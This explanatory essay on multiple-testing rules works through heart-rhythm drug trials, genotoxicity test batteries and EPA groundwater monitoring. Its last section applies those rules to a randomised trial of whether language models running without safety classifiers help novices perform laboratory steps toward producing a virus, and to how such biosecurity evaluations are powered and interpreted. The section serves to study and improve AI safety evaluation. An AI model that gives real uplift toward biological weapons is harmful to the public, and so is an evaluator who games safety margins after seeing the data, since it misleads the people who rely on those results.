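As with the migraine pill that relieves only pain, the worst case is a drug with a single fault. A drug whose effect is exactly 10 milliseconds at one time point and zero at the others has close to a 5% chance of passing. A drug whose effect is exactly 10 milliseconds at all ten time points would have to pass by luck at each one, and if the results were independent, the chance of that would be 0.05¹⁰, or practically zero.

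In *A Multivariate Approach to Sample Size Calculations for Thorough QT Studies*, Anand, Murray and Koch call the method very conservative for this kind of reason, but say that regulators favour it because it does not compromise consumers' interests. The null hypothesis here is that the drug is dangerous, so alpha limits the risk of missing a danger, while the sponsor bears the risk of a false alarm.

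The same trial can need the opposite rule for its positive control. In the midostaurin study, the antibiotic moxifloxacin had to lengthen the interval by more than 5 milliseconds at one or more of five time points, so each time point added another chance of error. If the true effect were exactly 5 milliseconds at all five and the results were independent, testing each at 5% without a correction would give a 23% chance that the control would appear to exceed 5 milliseconds.

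That mistake could also harm patients. Berger's proof assumes that the measurements are unbiased. If the people reading the ECGs consistently misjudge where the interval ends, a dangerous drug may look harmless at every time point. The positive control is included to expose this problem.

### What a clean sheet costs

If a safe drug passes each of ten independent tests 98% of the time, it passes all ten only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). With twenty tests, it passes them all 67% of the time, and with a hundred, 13%. To pass all ten 98% of the time, it must pass each one 99.8% of the time, which would take about 50% more volunteers in a thorough QT study.

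In the linifanib trial, the upper bounds lie about 3.7 milliseconds above the estimates, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 milliseconds. The figures below show how quickly the drawback grows in a trial with that precision.

| True effect at every time point | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing ten independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | 99.8% | 98% |
| 3 milliseconds | 93% | 50% |
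| 5 milliseconds | 72% | 4% |

A trial of this size would therefore flag about half of all drugs with a steady 3-millisecond effect, although effects that small do not seem to cause torsade. In practice, readings from the same person are correlated, which raises the chance of passing all ten, though never above the chance of passing any single one.

A drug's chance of passing every test also depends on how its effect changes over time. Anand and colleagues consider drugs with the same maximum effect of 3 milliseconds. Some have that effect at all five time points, while for others it rises and falls (1, 2, 3, 2, 1). If a drug with a 3-millisecond effect passes a single test 98% of the time and the results are independent, the drug with the steady effect passes all five tests 90% of the time, and the drug whose effect rises and falls passes them 97% of the time.

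Part of the difficulty comes from picking the largest of several noisy estimates. If a drug has no effect, the largest of ten independent estimates, each with a standard error of 2.2 milliseconds, would average about 3.4 milliseconds.

Co-primary endpoints have the same problem, which is why 80% power on each of two endpoints fell to 64% on both. The FDA does not allow a slightly looser alpha, and one would not make up the loss. A two-sided alpha of 7% raises the chance of succeeding on both only to 70%, and getting back to 80% takes an alpha of about 12%. At 12%, a migraine drug that relieved only pain would be more than twice as likely to pass the other test by luck. Recruiting about a third more patients would restore the power without increasing that risk.

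The FDA advises sponsors to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints. Co-primary endpoints are hard to avoid in trials of combination vaccines, because the vaccine has to work against each disease it is meant to prevent.

Another option in migraine is to count a patient as a success only if both the pain and the other symptom have gone, and to run one test on the number of successes. This avoids multiplicity, but a pass no longer shows that the drug works on each symptom. Suppose a drug doubles the share of patients free of pain from 20% to 40% and leaves the share free of nausea at 50%. If the two symptoms are independent, the share free of both doubles from 10% to 20%, and the drug can pass without doing anything for nausea.

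Statisticians have also looked for a more powerful test of the QT data. *A comparison of several methods for analyzing data from thorough QT studies* (2010) used simulations to compare three proposals with the intersection-union test. Two did not improve on it considerably. The third had much more power, but its error rate was above 5%, so sponsors would have got fewer false alarms partly because the test missed more dangers.

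### One model in place of many tests

Since 2015, ICH's *E14 Q&As (R3)* has allowed sponsors to base the decision instead on a *concentration-response model*, which relates the change in the interval to the amount of drug in the blood. The model is usually a straight line fitted to the readings from all doses and times together. If the line starts at zero and rises by 1 millisecond for every 50 nanograms per millilitre, and the concentration in patients' blood may reach 200 nanograms per millilitre, the predicted effect is 4 milliseconds.

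The sponsor then makes one comparison instead of ten. The upper confidence bound has to be below 10 milliseconds at the highest concentration patients are likely to reach, for example when their kidneys clear the drug slowly or another medicine raises its level.

The model has more power because it uses every reading to estimate the same line, rather than picking the largest of several noisy estimates. It can also predict the effect of doses that the trial did not include. Companies already measure drug concentrations in their first small trials, so they can often add good ECG recordings there and skip the separate study.

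Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, reviewed 424 QT study reports that the FDA received between 2016 and August 2024. Thorough QT studies that relied mainly on the model had a smaller median sample size than those that tested each time point, by 67% when separate groups took each treatment and by 35% when each volunteer took all of them. Thorough studies fell from 75% of reports in 2016 to 41% in 2023, while assessments built on early trials rose from 6% to 39%. For nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid, the clinical QT evidence came from ten healthy volunteers.

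Ten people would usually be far too few to pass at every time point. ICH says investigators should not apply the time-by-time test to a study designed for the model unless the study has enough power for it. It also points out that the two methods test different hypotheses. The older time-by-time test is about the effect at each time after a dose, while the model is about the effect at a given concentration.

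The limit on the chance of missing a danger now depends on the model being right, which Berger's argument did not require. Macimorelin, a drug for diagnosing growth hormone deficiency, is an example of how the model can be wrong. In a thorough QT study at one high dose, the QT interval lengthened some time after the drug's concentration had peaked. A standard way of modelling such a delay would have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But an FDA reviewer found that in an earlier trial with three doses, the interval followed the same course over time at the two lower doses as at the highest. The model could therefore have underestimated the danger at lower doses.

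Such cases are a minority. Ji and colleagues found that analysts had used a concentration model in 76% of 70 reports on drugs that did lengthen the interval. The main reasons for not using one were a delay of this sort (14% of all the reports) and an effect that did not rise steadily with concentration (9%).

Choosing among models is another source of multiplicity. ICH warns that different models can give conflicting answers from the same data. A sponsor who tried several could report the one that cleared the drug, so ICH wants the model, its assumptions and the criteria for selecting it fixed before the analysis. It also asks sponsors to inspect how the interval changed over time.

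A small trial that finds no effect may have been unable to detect one. Sponsors can omit the positive control that checks for this if they test concentrations well above those expected in patients, normally at least twice as high. The revised answers in EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022) now allow a lower multiple if a laboratory test on the heart's potassium channel and an animal study are both clean. In the nirmatrelvir trial, the concentrations were only 1.5 times the highest that the FDA expected in patients, but the laboratory and animal results compensated for the shortfall.

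### A battery of tests for gene damage

Chemicals that damage DNA can cause cancer. Testing for cancer directly means dosing rats and mice for about two years, so companies first run quicker tests on cells. No single test detects every kind of DNA damage, so toxicologists use several, and they have traditionally counted even one positive result against the chemical.

In 2005 David Kirkland and three colleagues measured how well this worked, in *Evaluation of the ability of a battery of three in vitro genotoxicity tests to discriminate rodent carcinogens and non-carcinogens*. They collected published results for 553 chemicals that cause cancer in rodents and 177 that had not done so in either sex of rats or mice. *Sensitivity* is the share of carcinogens that test positive, and *specificity* is the share of non-carcinogens that test negative.

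| Test | What it looks for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Mutations in bacteria | 59% | 74% |
| Mouse lymphoma | Mutations and larger damage in mouse cells | 73% | 39% |
| Micronucleus | Stray pieces of chromosome after cells divide | 79% | 31% |
| Chromosome aberration | Broken or rearranged chromosomes | 66% | 45% |

The battery consisted of the Ames test, the mouse lymphoma test and one of the two chromosome tests. Of the 206 carcinogens given all three tests, only 19 were negative in every one, and most of those either caused cancer without damaging DNA or damaged it very weakly. But 75% to 95% of the non-carcinogens were positive in at least one test, depending on the combination of tests.

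Like the QT rule, this one requires a product to pass every test, but the null hypotheses are reversed. In each cell test, the null hypothesis is that the chemical does no damage, and the chemical passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis. Berger's argument therefore doesn't limit the risk of missing a dangerous chemical, because almost any chemical will pass an insensitive test. Finding out how many carcinogens pass requires running the tests on known ones, as Kirkland and colleagues did.

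Chance explains few of the false alarms. Three independent tests of a harmless chemical at an alpha of 5% would give at least one positive result 14% of the time, not 75% or more. In most cases the chemical probably did damage the cells, but under conditions that would not arise in an animal. Laboratories tested very high concentrations, at which cells were often dying for other reasons, and many of the cell lines had lost normal ways of responding to DNA damage. Dividing alpha by three would prevent few of these false alarms, and repeating the test would not help much either, because the same chemical would damage the same cells again.

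A rough calculation compares the any-signal rule with the alternatives. It uses the sensitivities and specificities for the Ames, mouse lymphoma and chromosome aberration tests and assumes that their results are independent.

| Rule for flagging a chemical | Carcinogens flagged | Non-carcinogens flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three positive | 96% | 87% | 1.1 |
| At least two positive | 73% | 46% | 1.6 |
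| All three positive | 28% | 9% | 3.2 |
| Ames test alone positive | 59% | 26% | 2.3 |

The ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds that a chemical is a carcinogen. Under the any-signal rule, a flag hardly raises those odds. If one chemical in ten is a carcinogen, about one flagged chemical in nine will be. A positive Ames test is much stronger evidence than a positive result in at least one of the three tests, because the two tests on mammalian cells add so many false alarms. But requiring all three to be positive would miss more than two-thirds of carcinogens.

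Negative results in all three gene-damage tests are more informative. Kirkland and colleagues calculated that they made a chemical more than twice as likely to be a non-carcinogen as a carcinogen. But few non-carcinogens test negative in all three.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for new drugs. Researchers often chose chemicals for long-term animal studies because they already suspected them, so the non-carcinogens in the data set may have been unusually likely to fail a cell test. Rodent studies are also an imperfect guide to whether a chemical causes cancer in people. But the reported specificities are below 50%, so the battery's true specificity could be much higher and still be poor.

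### From one signal to a closer look

A rule that acts on any signal is easier to accept when the signal leads to more investigation rather than a verdict on the drug. ICH has taken this approach to heart-rhythm testing from the start. E14 says that a positive QT study does not imply that the drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, and calls for more ECGs in later trials. The 2015 E14 Q&As scale the response to the size of the effect.

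| Finding in the QT study | Usual response in later trials |
|---|---|
| Negative at the normal dose, 10–20 milliseconds at a higher dose that patients are unlikely to reach | Routine ECGs |
| Positive at the normal dose, with a mean effect below 20 milliseconds | Intensive ECG monitoring in the large late-stage trials |
| Mean effect above 20 milliseconds at the normal dose | Intensive monitoring of all patients from the middle-stage trials on, possibly with 24-hour recordings |

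A false alarm under this scheme costs money and causes some inconvenience, but it need not keep a useful drug off the market. According to Ji and colleagues, the United States has not withdrawn any drug because of torsade since the FDA adopted the guidelines. The rule is only part of the reason, because companies have also become better at avoiding molecules that block the heart's potassium channel. The withdrawal record also omits useful drugs that companies may have abandoned early for fear of a positive result, a loss that Ji and colleagues say still worries scientists.

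Genetic toxicology moved in the same direction. The ICH guideline S2(R1), completed in 2011, cut the usual top concentration for tests on mammalian cells from 10 millimolar to 1. It also let companies use a second version of the standard battery, which omits those tests and combines the Ames test with measurements in two tissues of live animals.

If a drug tests positive in mammalian cells, the company can look for a harmless explanation, such as damage that occurs only in dying cells, or run further tests in animals. Reviewers then weigh all the evidence. A positive Ames test is harder to explain away, which makes sense because the Ames test has a lower false-positive rate.

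Paul Fowler and colleagues reported in 2012 that hamster cell lines gave more misleading positives than human cells with a working p53 gene, which helps cells respond to DNA damage. Kirkland and colleagues argued in 2011 that the mouse lymphoma test was unnecessary. Among 962 carcinogens and chemicals known to damage genes in live animals, the Ames and micronucleus tests together detected almost all of those that a set of cell tests could be expected to catch. Dropping a test that adds many false alarms and few detections is a better remedy than adjusting alpha.

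Follow-up testing also increases the number of missed dangers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chemicals are carcinogens, and the battery flags 91 of them along with 675 to 855 harmless ones. If follow-up confirms 90% of the flagged carcinogens and clears 80% of the flagged harmless ones, the false alarms fall to between 135 and 171. But follow-up also wrongly clears nine carcinogens, doubling the number missed from 9 to 18.

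S2(R1) sets no limit on that combined figure, and a limit would be hard to set for a judgment that weighs several kinds of evidence. Regulators can calculate the combined error rate of the first test and the retest when the retest is another measurement of the same kind, as in groundwater monitoring.

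## Groundwater monitoring: hundreds of tests a year and a second sample before the alarm

When a well beside a landfill gives a high reading, the operator can take a second sample and measure it the same way. Waste sites in the United States rely on these second samples because even an ordinary site runs hundreds of tests a year.

The rules come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates hazardous-waste sites and municipal landfills under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976. Operators sample wells around the site and compare them with *background* measurements, usually from wells where the groundwater has not yet passed under the waste. The null hypothesis is that a well is clean, meaning its water is no different from background.

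The Code of Federal Regulations requires a separate test for each hazardous chemical in each well. A site with 20 wells and 10 chemicals, tested twice a year, runs 400 tests a year. A single significant increase can move the whole site from *detection monitoring* to *compliance monitoring*, where the operator has to test for many more chemicals and compare their concentrations with fixed limits such as drinking-water standards. Exceeding one of those limits leads to a clean-up, which reverses the null hypothesis because the operator then has to show that concentrations have fallen below the limit.

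### A minimum alpha

The early rules prescribed a form of t-test with an alpha of at least 1%. In 1987 EPA acknowledged complaints that this test took too little account of the number of comparisons and could produce false alarms. EPA's *Statistical Methods for Evaluating Ground-Water Monitoring Data from Hazardous Waste Facilities* (1988) replaced the test but kept a minimum alpha. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) requires an alpha of at least 1% for a test of an individual well and an overall false-positive rate of at least 5% for a procedure that compares several wells.

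Drug regulators set a maximum for alpha, but EPA set a minimum because it was concerned that a lower alpha would reduce power too much. The minimum alpha was a substitute for a minimum power, which EPA could not require without first specifying how large an increase in each chemical matters. Too little was known about the health effects to specify that.

The 1% minimum false-positive rate per test made false alarms almost inevitable at larger sites. With 400 independent tests a year at that rate, a clean site has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm a year and averages four. But the minimum did not apply to some methods, including *prediction limits*, which use background data to set a ceiling for future measurements. EPA later based its solution on that exemption.

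### A limit on false alarms and a minimum power

EPA's *Unified Guidance* (2009), a statistical manual for operators and regulators, recommends that every monitoring programme meet two requirements.

The first concerns the *site-wide false positive rate*, the chance that a clean site has at least one false alarm, in any well and for any chemical, over a year. EPA suggests a target of 10%, but a state can choose a different figure, such as 5%. This is a family-wise error rate in which the family is all of a site's tests in a year. Counting by the year holds sites that test quarterly to the same target as sites that test annually.

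The second requirement is power. Within a year, each test should have at least a 55–60% chance of detecting a rise of three standard deviations above the background average, and an 80–85% chance for a rise of four. EPA took these figures from a benchmark test with a 1% annual false alarm rate and ten background measurements.

The power calculation assumes that only one chemical is contaminating one well, the hardest case to detect. If a site uses several kinds of test, the weakest has to meet the standard, and EPA advises against averaging their power. If the test for a fast-moving chemical is weak and the test for a slow-moving one is strong, the average could look adequate even though the site would miss the early signs of a leak.

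An operator can easily meet either requirement alone, by setting the limit very high to avoid false alarms or very low to catch every leak. Meeting both requires enough data, so an operator whose programme does not meet both has to collect more measurements, retest or run fewer tests.

The size of an increase in standard deviations doesn't measure its effect on health. In one of EPA's examples, lead averages 6 parts per billion in the background, with a standard deviation of 2, and the permitted limit is 15. Lead would have to rise by 4.5 standard deviations to reach the limit, so a test that falls short of EPA's general standard may still be good enough to detect that rise.

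### Five rules at one site

A prediction limit has the form

limit = x̄ + κs

where x̄ is the background average, s is the background standard deviation and κ is a multiplier that depends on the number of tests and the plan for retesting. In a *one-of-two* plan, the operator takes a second sample only if the first is above the limit, and the well passes if the second is below it. One-of-three and one-of-four plans allow two and three extra samples, and a single result below the limit is enough to pass.

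If a clean sample has probability ω of exceeding the limit, and the samples are independent, a one-of-m plan gives a false alarm for that well and chemical with probability ω^m. Across r tests, the site-wide rate is

1 − (1 − ω^m)^r

To keep the site-wide false alarm rate at 10% across 400 tests, each complete test can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.025%. Bonferroni's correction alone achieves this by setting a very high limit. A one-of-two plan raises an alarm only if both the first sample and the resample exceed the limit, so ω, the chance that a single clean sample exceeds it, can be as high as about 1.6%, because 1.6% of 1.6% is about 0.025%.

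The calculations below are for the site with 20 wells and 10 chemicals. They assume that measurements are normally distributed, that the background average and standard deviation are known exactly, and that a leak has raised the level of one chemical in one well by three standard deviations.

| Rule | Limit, in standard deviations above average | Chance of any false alarm in a year at a clean site | Chance of detecting the leak in one round | Chance of detecting it in either of two rounds |
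|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 1% per test | 2.33 | 98% | 75% | 94% |
| Bonferroni alone | 3.48 | 10% | 32% | 53% |
| One-of-two | 2.15 | 10% | 64% | 87% |
| One-of-three | 1.53 | 10% | 80% | 96% |
| One-of-four | 1.15 | 10% | 88% | 99% |

The one-of-two plan has twice the power of a single round of tests with Bonferroni's correction, at the same false alarm rate. A clean well rarely exceeds the limit twice, but the contaminated well exceeds it 80% of the time in each sample, and so 64% of the time in both. A clean site needs only about six measurements a year on top of the original 400.

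Taking two samples every time and testing their average would do better still, with 78% power in one round, but it would require 800 measurements a year instead of about 406.

Operators of real sites have to estimate background levels, which lowers the power of every rule. In a rough calculation with 40 background measurements for each chemical, the chance of detecting the leak within a year is 39% with Bonferroni's correction, which is too low for EPA's standard, and 78% with the one-of-two plan, which is high enough.

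### Why operators should test fewer chemicals

A laboratory can measure as many as 100 substances in a water sample. EPA's *Unified Guidance* calls it a common misperception that testing for all of them is the safest course. It may seem safest because most industrial solvents should not be in groundwater at all, and each extra chemical looks like another chance to catch a leak.

If the site tests 40 chemicals instead of 10, it runs 1,600 tests a year, and the false alarm rate for each test has to fall from 0.025% to about 0.006%. Under a one-of-two plan, the chance of detecting the same leak in one round drops from 64% to 52%. The extra 30 chemicals help only if the leak contains some of them and the original 10 would have missed it.

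Testing for more chemicals often adds little, because contaminants tend to occur together. Benzene, toluene, ethylbenzene and xylenes usually appear as a group at petroleum refineries, and one chlorinated solvent can break down into ten or twelve related compounds. Two or three chemicals from each group may be enough. EPA suggests formally testing perhaps 10 to 15 in total, chosen because the waste contains them, they move easily through the ground and a laboratory can reliably detect them.

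Operators should still measure the others. For a chemical that has never appeared in the background samples, EPA recommends the *Double Quantification rule*, which confirms an exceedance when two consecutive samples from the same well contain a measurable amount. These chemicals don't count towards the 10% target. Laboratories commonly set the reporting limit, the lowest amount they will report as a measurement, at three to ten times the lowest level they can detect, so two false readings in a row should be very rare.

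EPA's example of a medium-sized site has 20 wells and 40 chemicals, which make 800 combinations. Thirty of the chemicals have never been detected, so the operator applies this rule to them and runs only 200 formal tests in an annual round.

But pruning leaves some chemicals that occasionally turn up in the background off the formal list. Neither the prediction limits nor the Double Quantification rule covers them, so a leak made up only of those chemicals would not set off a formal alarm. EPA therefore recommends reviewing the list every three to five years, since the waste in an active site can change.

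### Wells that vary together

The formula for the site-wide rate treats every combination of well and chemical as independent. EPA uses this assumption to divide the 10% among the tests but does not claim that it is true.

Some wells naturally contain more of a mineral than others because the rock around them differs. Comparing such a well with background wells could flag it every time, however many samples the operator took. EPA's remedy is to compare each well with its own earlier measurements, provided the well was clean when those measurements began.

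A new well may have only a few measurements. In EPA's example of a small landfill, each well has six, and a one-of-two plan has too little power. But if measurements vary by a similar amount within each well, the operator can estimate one standard deviation from all 11 wells together, which gives the plan enough power.

When wells do share a background, an error in it affects all of them. If the background samples happen to be low, the limit is too low for every well, so false alarms cluster at the same sites and fewer clean sites have any. Correlated endpoints in a drug trial have the same effect.

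The effect on a retest is the opposite, because the first and second samples from a well are compared with the same limit. If that limit is too low, a clean well is more likely to exceed it twice. With 40 background measurements, 20 wells, 10 chemicals and one round a year, ignoring this would put the one-of-two limit at about 2.09 standard deviations above the average. EPA's tables, which allow for it, give 2.18. A rough calculation suggests that using the lower limit would raise the site-wide false-alarm rate from 10% to about 14%.

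A change at the laboratory can also raise the readings from every well in one round. EPA suggests checking for rises and falls that all the wells share and removing any such shift from the data before running the tests.

### When a second sample helps

Retesting works only if the second sample provides new information. Splitting one bottle of water and measuring both halves checks for laboratory error but not for natural variation in the groundwater. If the second result always agreed with the first, the one-of-two plan above would have a site-wide false alarm rate of more than 99%, because its lower limit keeps false alarms rare only when two independent samples have to exceed it.

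Groundwater can move slowly, so samples taken close together may come from nearly the same water. An earlier rule required operators to resample within a month, but in 2006 EPA let them agree on a schedule that suits the site. For chemicals never detected before, EPA suggests waiting one or two months.

For other chemicals, EPA says that up to three independent resamples may be practical between half-yearly rounds, but it also cites recommendations to sample no more than once a quarter. A site that followed those recommendations would have time for only one resample before the next round. The one-of-three and one-of-four plans look best in the table, but their extra samples might not be independent at such a site.

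The delay from resampling also has to be tolerable, because a contaminated well must fail every sample before the alarm is confirmed, whereas a clean well can pass on its first. A few months may matter little for a slow plume far from any drinking-water well, but may matter a great deal if people are already drinking the water.

Finally, retesting can miss contamination that has passed before the operator takes the second sample. If a pulse raises the first sample by three standard deviations but is gone by the second, the one-of-two plan would flag the well only about 1% of the time, whereas Bonferroni's correction, which uses the first sample alone, would flag it 32% of the time. EPA warns against waiting too long for the second sample because the groundwater's depth or direction of flow can change with the seasons.

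### Objections from operators and regulators

Operators can object that a 10% chance of a false alarm each year is still high, because a clean site would have about a 65% chance of at least one over a ten-year permit. EPA accepts that some false alarms will occur and points out that operators can try to show that an increase came from sampling error, laboratory error or natural variation. This is a reasonable safeguard, although the operator has to produce the evidence.

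A regulator could fairly object that informal resampling gives the polluter a second chance. The operator keeps the ordinary 1% limit and rechecks any high result, which at the site above would cut the chance of detecting the leak in one round from 75% to 56%. A formal plan counts both samples as one test and lowers the limit to make up for the retest. It is still less likely to detect a leak than uncorrected testing, but people may stop taking alarms seriously at a site where uncorrected tests raise a false one almost every year.

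Using the same 10% target for every site also favours small sites. A site with 20 tests a year could detect the same leak 88% of the time with a one-of-two plan, compared with 64% at the site with 400. Each test could therefore protect people near a large landfill less. EPA's power requirement limits this difference, because a large site that doesn't meet it has to collect more background data, choose a stronger plan or cut its list of chemicals.

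Sites may not always follow this advice. ASTM (2017), which publishes technical standards, states in its guide to groundwater statistics that current practice often leads to too many false alarms, too many missed leaks or both.

Even a confirmed increase does not show where the contamination came from. At a landfill near the Atlantic coast, every well downstream of the waste had higher electrical conductivity than the one upstream, in one case more than ten times higher. The landfill was at first thought to have leaked. But the nearby river had even higher readings because the tides were mixing sea water into it, and that water had apparently seeped into the ground around the downstream wells. Resampling the wells would probably have confirmed the increase without revealing the mistake.

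## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices: no effect on the primary endpoint, a hint across the tasks

A groundwater operator can check a doubtful reading by taking another sample, but AI developers have no test that cheap for whether a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would help an amateur make a biological weapon. They can give the model exam questions, but a good score does not show what a beginner could do in a laboratory with the model's help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

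A randomised trial can directly measure how much AI helps novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

### 153 beginners and five tasks

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants had no teacher and no written protocol. The scientists who assessed their work did not know who had used a model.

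Three core tasks, all using low-risk materials, represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The preregistered primary endpoint was the share of participants who completed all three. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage from the models, gave a p-value of 0.759.

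The results for individual tasks looked slightly better for the models.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
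| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

The last four were the secondary endpoints.

### Judged by the rules for a drug

The trial did not reject the null hypothesis that the models give novices no help in succeeding at laboratory work. In a drug trial under the gatekeeping rules that applied to alirocumab, testing would have stopped there, and none of the secondary results could have supported a claim.

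The results for individual tasks would not have supported a claim of an effect even if the primary endpoint had not had to succeed first. The smallest p-value, 0.059 for growing cells, is above the trial's one-sided alpha of 0.05, which is already twice the FDA's usual 0.025. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would also reject none of the null hypotheses.

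Hong and colleagues did not correct the secondary tests for multiple testing, because each task reflects a distinct skill. That is reasonable if a reader wants to know about each skill separately, but harder to defend if the tasks together are meant to show whether language models help novices.

The choice matters for the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without, a difference that is significant at the 5% level but not at 1.25% (p = 0.025). In an exploratory analysis of all participants, the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). According to the paper's discussion, access to models "did improve cell culture performance". A drug company could not make that claim after missing its primary endpoint, although the effect may be real, as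 the unplanned finding on carvedilol was.

The researchers made two late changes to the plan. They replaced the statistical test because so few people had completed the core tasks, and after the trial ended they lowered the pass mark for producing a virus. They made both changes before the analysts knew which participants had used models, so nobody could have chosen them to favour one group.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

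The researchers had planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, points out that the actual completion rates were so low that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. With five completions in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 completions (17% of its members) for a significant result. Twelve would have given a p-value of 0.064.

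Hong and colleagues estimated the trial's power at about 36% if models doubled the odds of success and 73% if they tripled them. Recalculating with Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, gives about 24% and 59%, because the test is conservative when counts are small. The figures below come from that recalculation and assume that 6.6% of people succeed without a model.

| True completion rate with models | Ratio to the internet group | Chance of a significant result |
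|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.9 | 24% |
| 17% | 2.7 | 59% |
| 21% | 3.2 | 80% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 90% |
| 27% | 4.1 | 95% |

The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling. Detecting one with 95% power would take roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as the trial had. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR.

### Judged with missed danger as the error to avoid

A drug regulator can withhold approval when a trial fails, but in a safety assessment the same failure could lead a developer to release the model. A trial that missed a real effect because it was small or unlucky would make a dangerous model look safe.

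Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies of harmful *uplift*, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives its user, should for this reason reverse the usual priorities. They measure uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. They recommend planning for at least 95% power, at an alpha of 5%, to detect the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, for example five. They also recommend correcting leniently for multiple testing and reporting raw and corrected p-values, effect sizes and confidence intervals. If a result is not significant, they advise running an equivalence test before claiming that the model is safe.

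Researchers use an *equivalence test* to check whether an effect is small enough to ignore. They set an upper and a lower margin and test two null hypotheses, that the effect is at or above the upper margin and that it is at or below the lower one. Rejecting both shows that the effect lies between the margins. This is an intersection-union test, so each part can use the full alpha. For a safety claim only the upper margin matters, because a model that made novices worse at biology would not be dangerous in this way. The test then has the same form as the heart-rhythm test, in which the upper confidence bound must be below 10 milliseconds.

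Hong and colleagues did not set a margin, but their data allow a rough calculation for several possible margins. The null hypothesis is now that the models are dangerous, meaning that they multiply the completion rate by at least the factor in the first column.

| Smallest ratio that counts as dangerous | Completion rate it implies with models | p | Reject "dangerous" at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.16 | No |
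| 2 | 13% | 0.07 | No |
| 3 | 20% | 0.014 | Yes |
| 5 | 33% | Below 0.001 | Yes |

The upper confidence limit for the ratio was 2.62, so the trial rules out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. The data are also hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 7 percentage points. These limits are more informative than "no significant difference", and they exclude what most people had expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them.

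The trial also met the example standard that Vaccaro and colleagues give, with more than a 99% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, even though the researchers who ran it call it underpowered. But a fivefold margin may be too generous. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If that forecast is right, a fivefold increase more than doubles the risk, and a much smaller one could still be a serious concern.

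A fivefold margin is also meaningless for easy tasks. In the internet group, 55% succeeded in growing cells, so even if everyone using the model succeeded, the ratio of success rates would be only 1.8. A margin in percentage points would avoid this problem.

Whatever margin researchers choose, they need to fix it before they see the data. Someone who already knew that the upper limit was 2.62 could choose a margin of three to declare the models safe, or two to avoid doing so.

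A stricter developer might want to rule out a doubling on every task as well as on the whole sequence. The trial ruled one out for measuring liquids, growing cells and assembling DNA, whose upper limits are all below two, but not for the other two tasks. As with the heart-rhythm tests, adding tasks to this rule cannot raise the chance of missing a danger, but it makes a harmless model harder to clear.

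### What the confidence limits leave out

These calculations account only for chance in who was assigned to which group. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, warns in his post for METR that such trials may underestimate what people could do in practice, because many participants are slow to learn how to use a model well. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image for help with troubleshooting. But participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

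A thorough QT study addresses a similar worry by including a drug known to lengthen the QT interval. A third group with a human tutor could serve the same purpose here. If the tutor did not raise the completion rate either, the likely problem would be the tasks or the eight-week period, and the result for the models would be much less reassuring.

AI help appears to have a larger effect on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models answered over 17% of questions correctly, against about 5% for novices with the internet alone. The laboratory trial suggests that much of this advantage disappears in hands-on work, though the two studies used different tasks and different people.

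### The hint across the tasks

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. That alone is weak evidence, because five coin tosses give four or more heads 19% of the time. The group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the third, so an early lead tends to persist in later steps.

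Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. It estimates an effect for each task and moves the estimates towards one another, much as Greenland and Robins had suggested in their reply to Rothman. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that language models multiply the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is above 1. For the full core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This differs from the raw ratio of 0.79 because there were only nine completions of the full sequence, and the model also uses results from the individual tasks.

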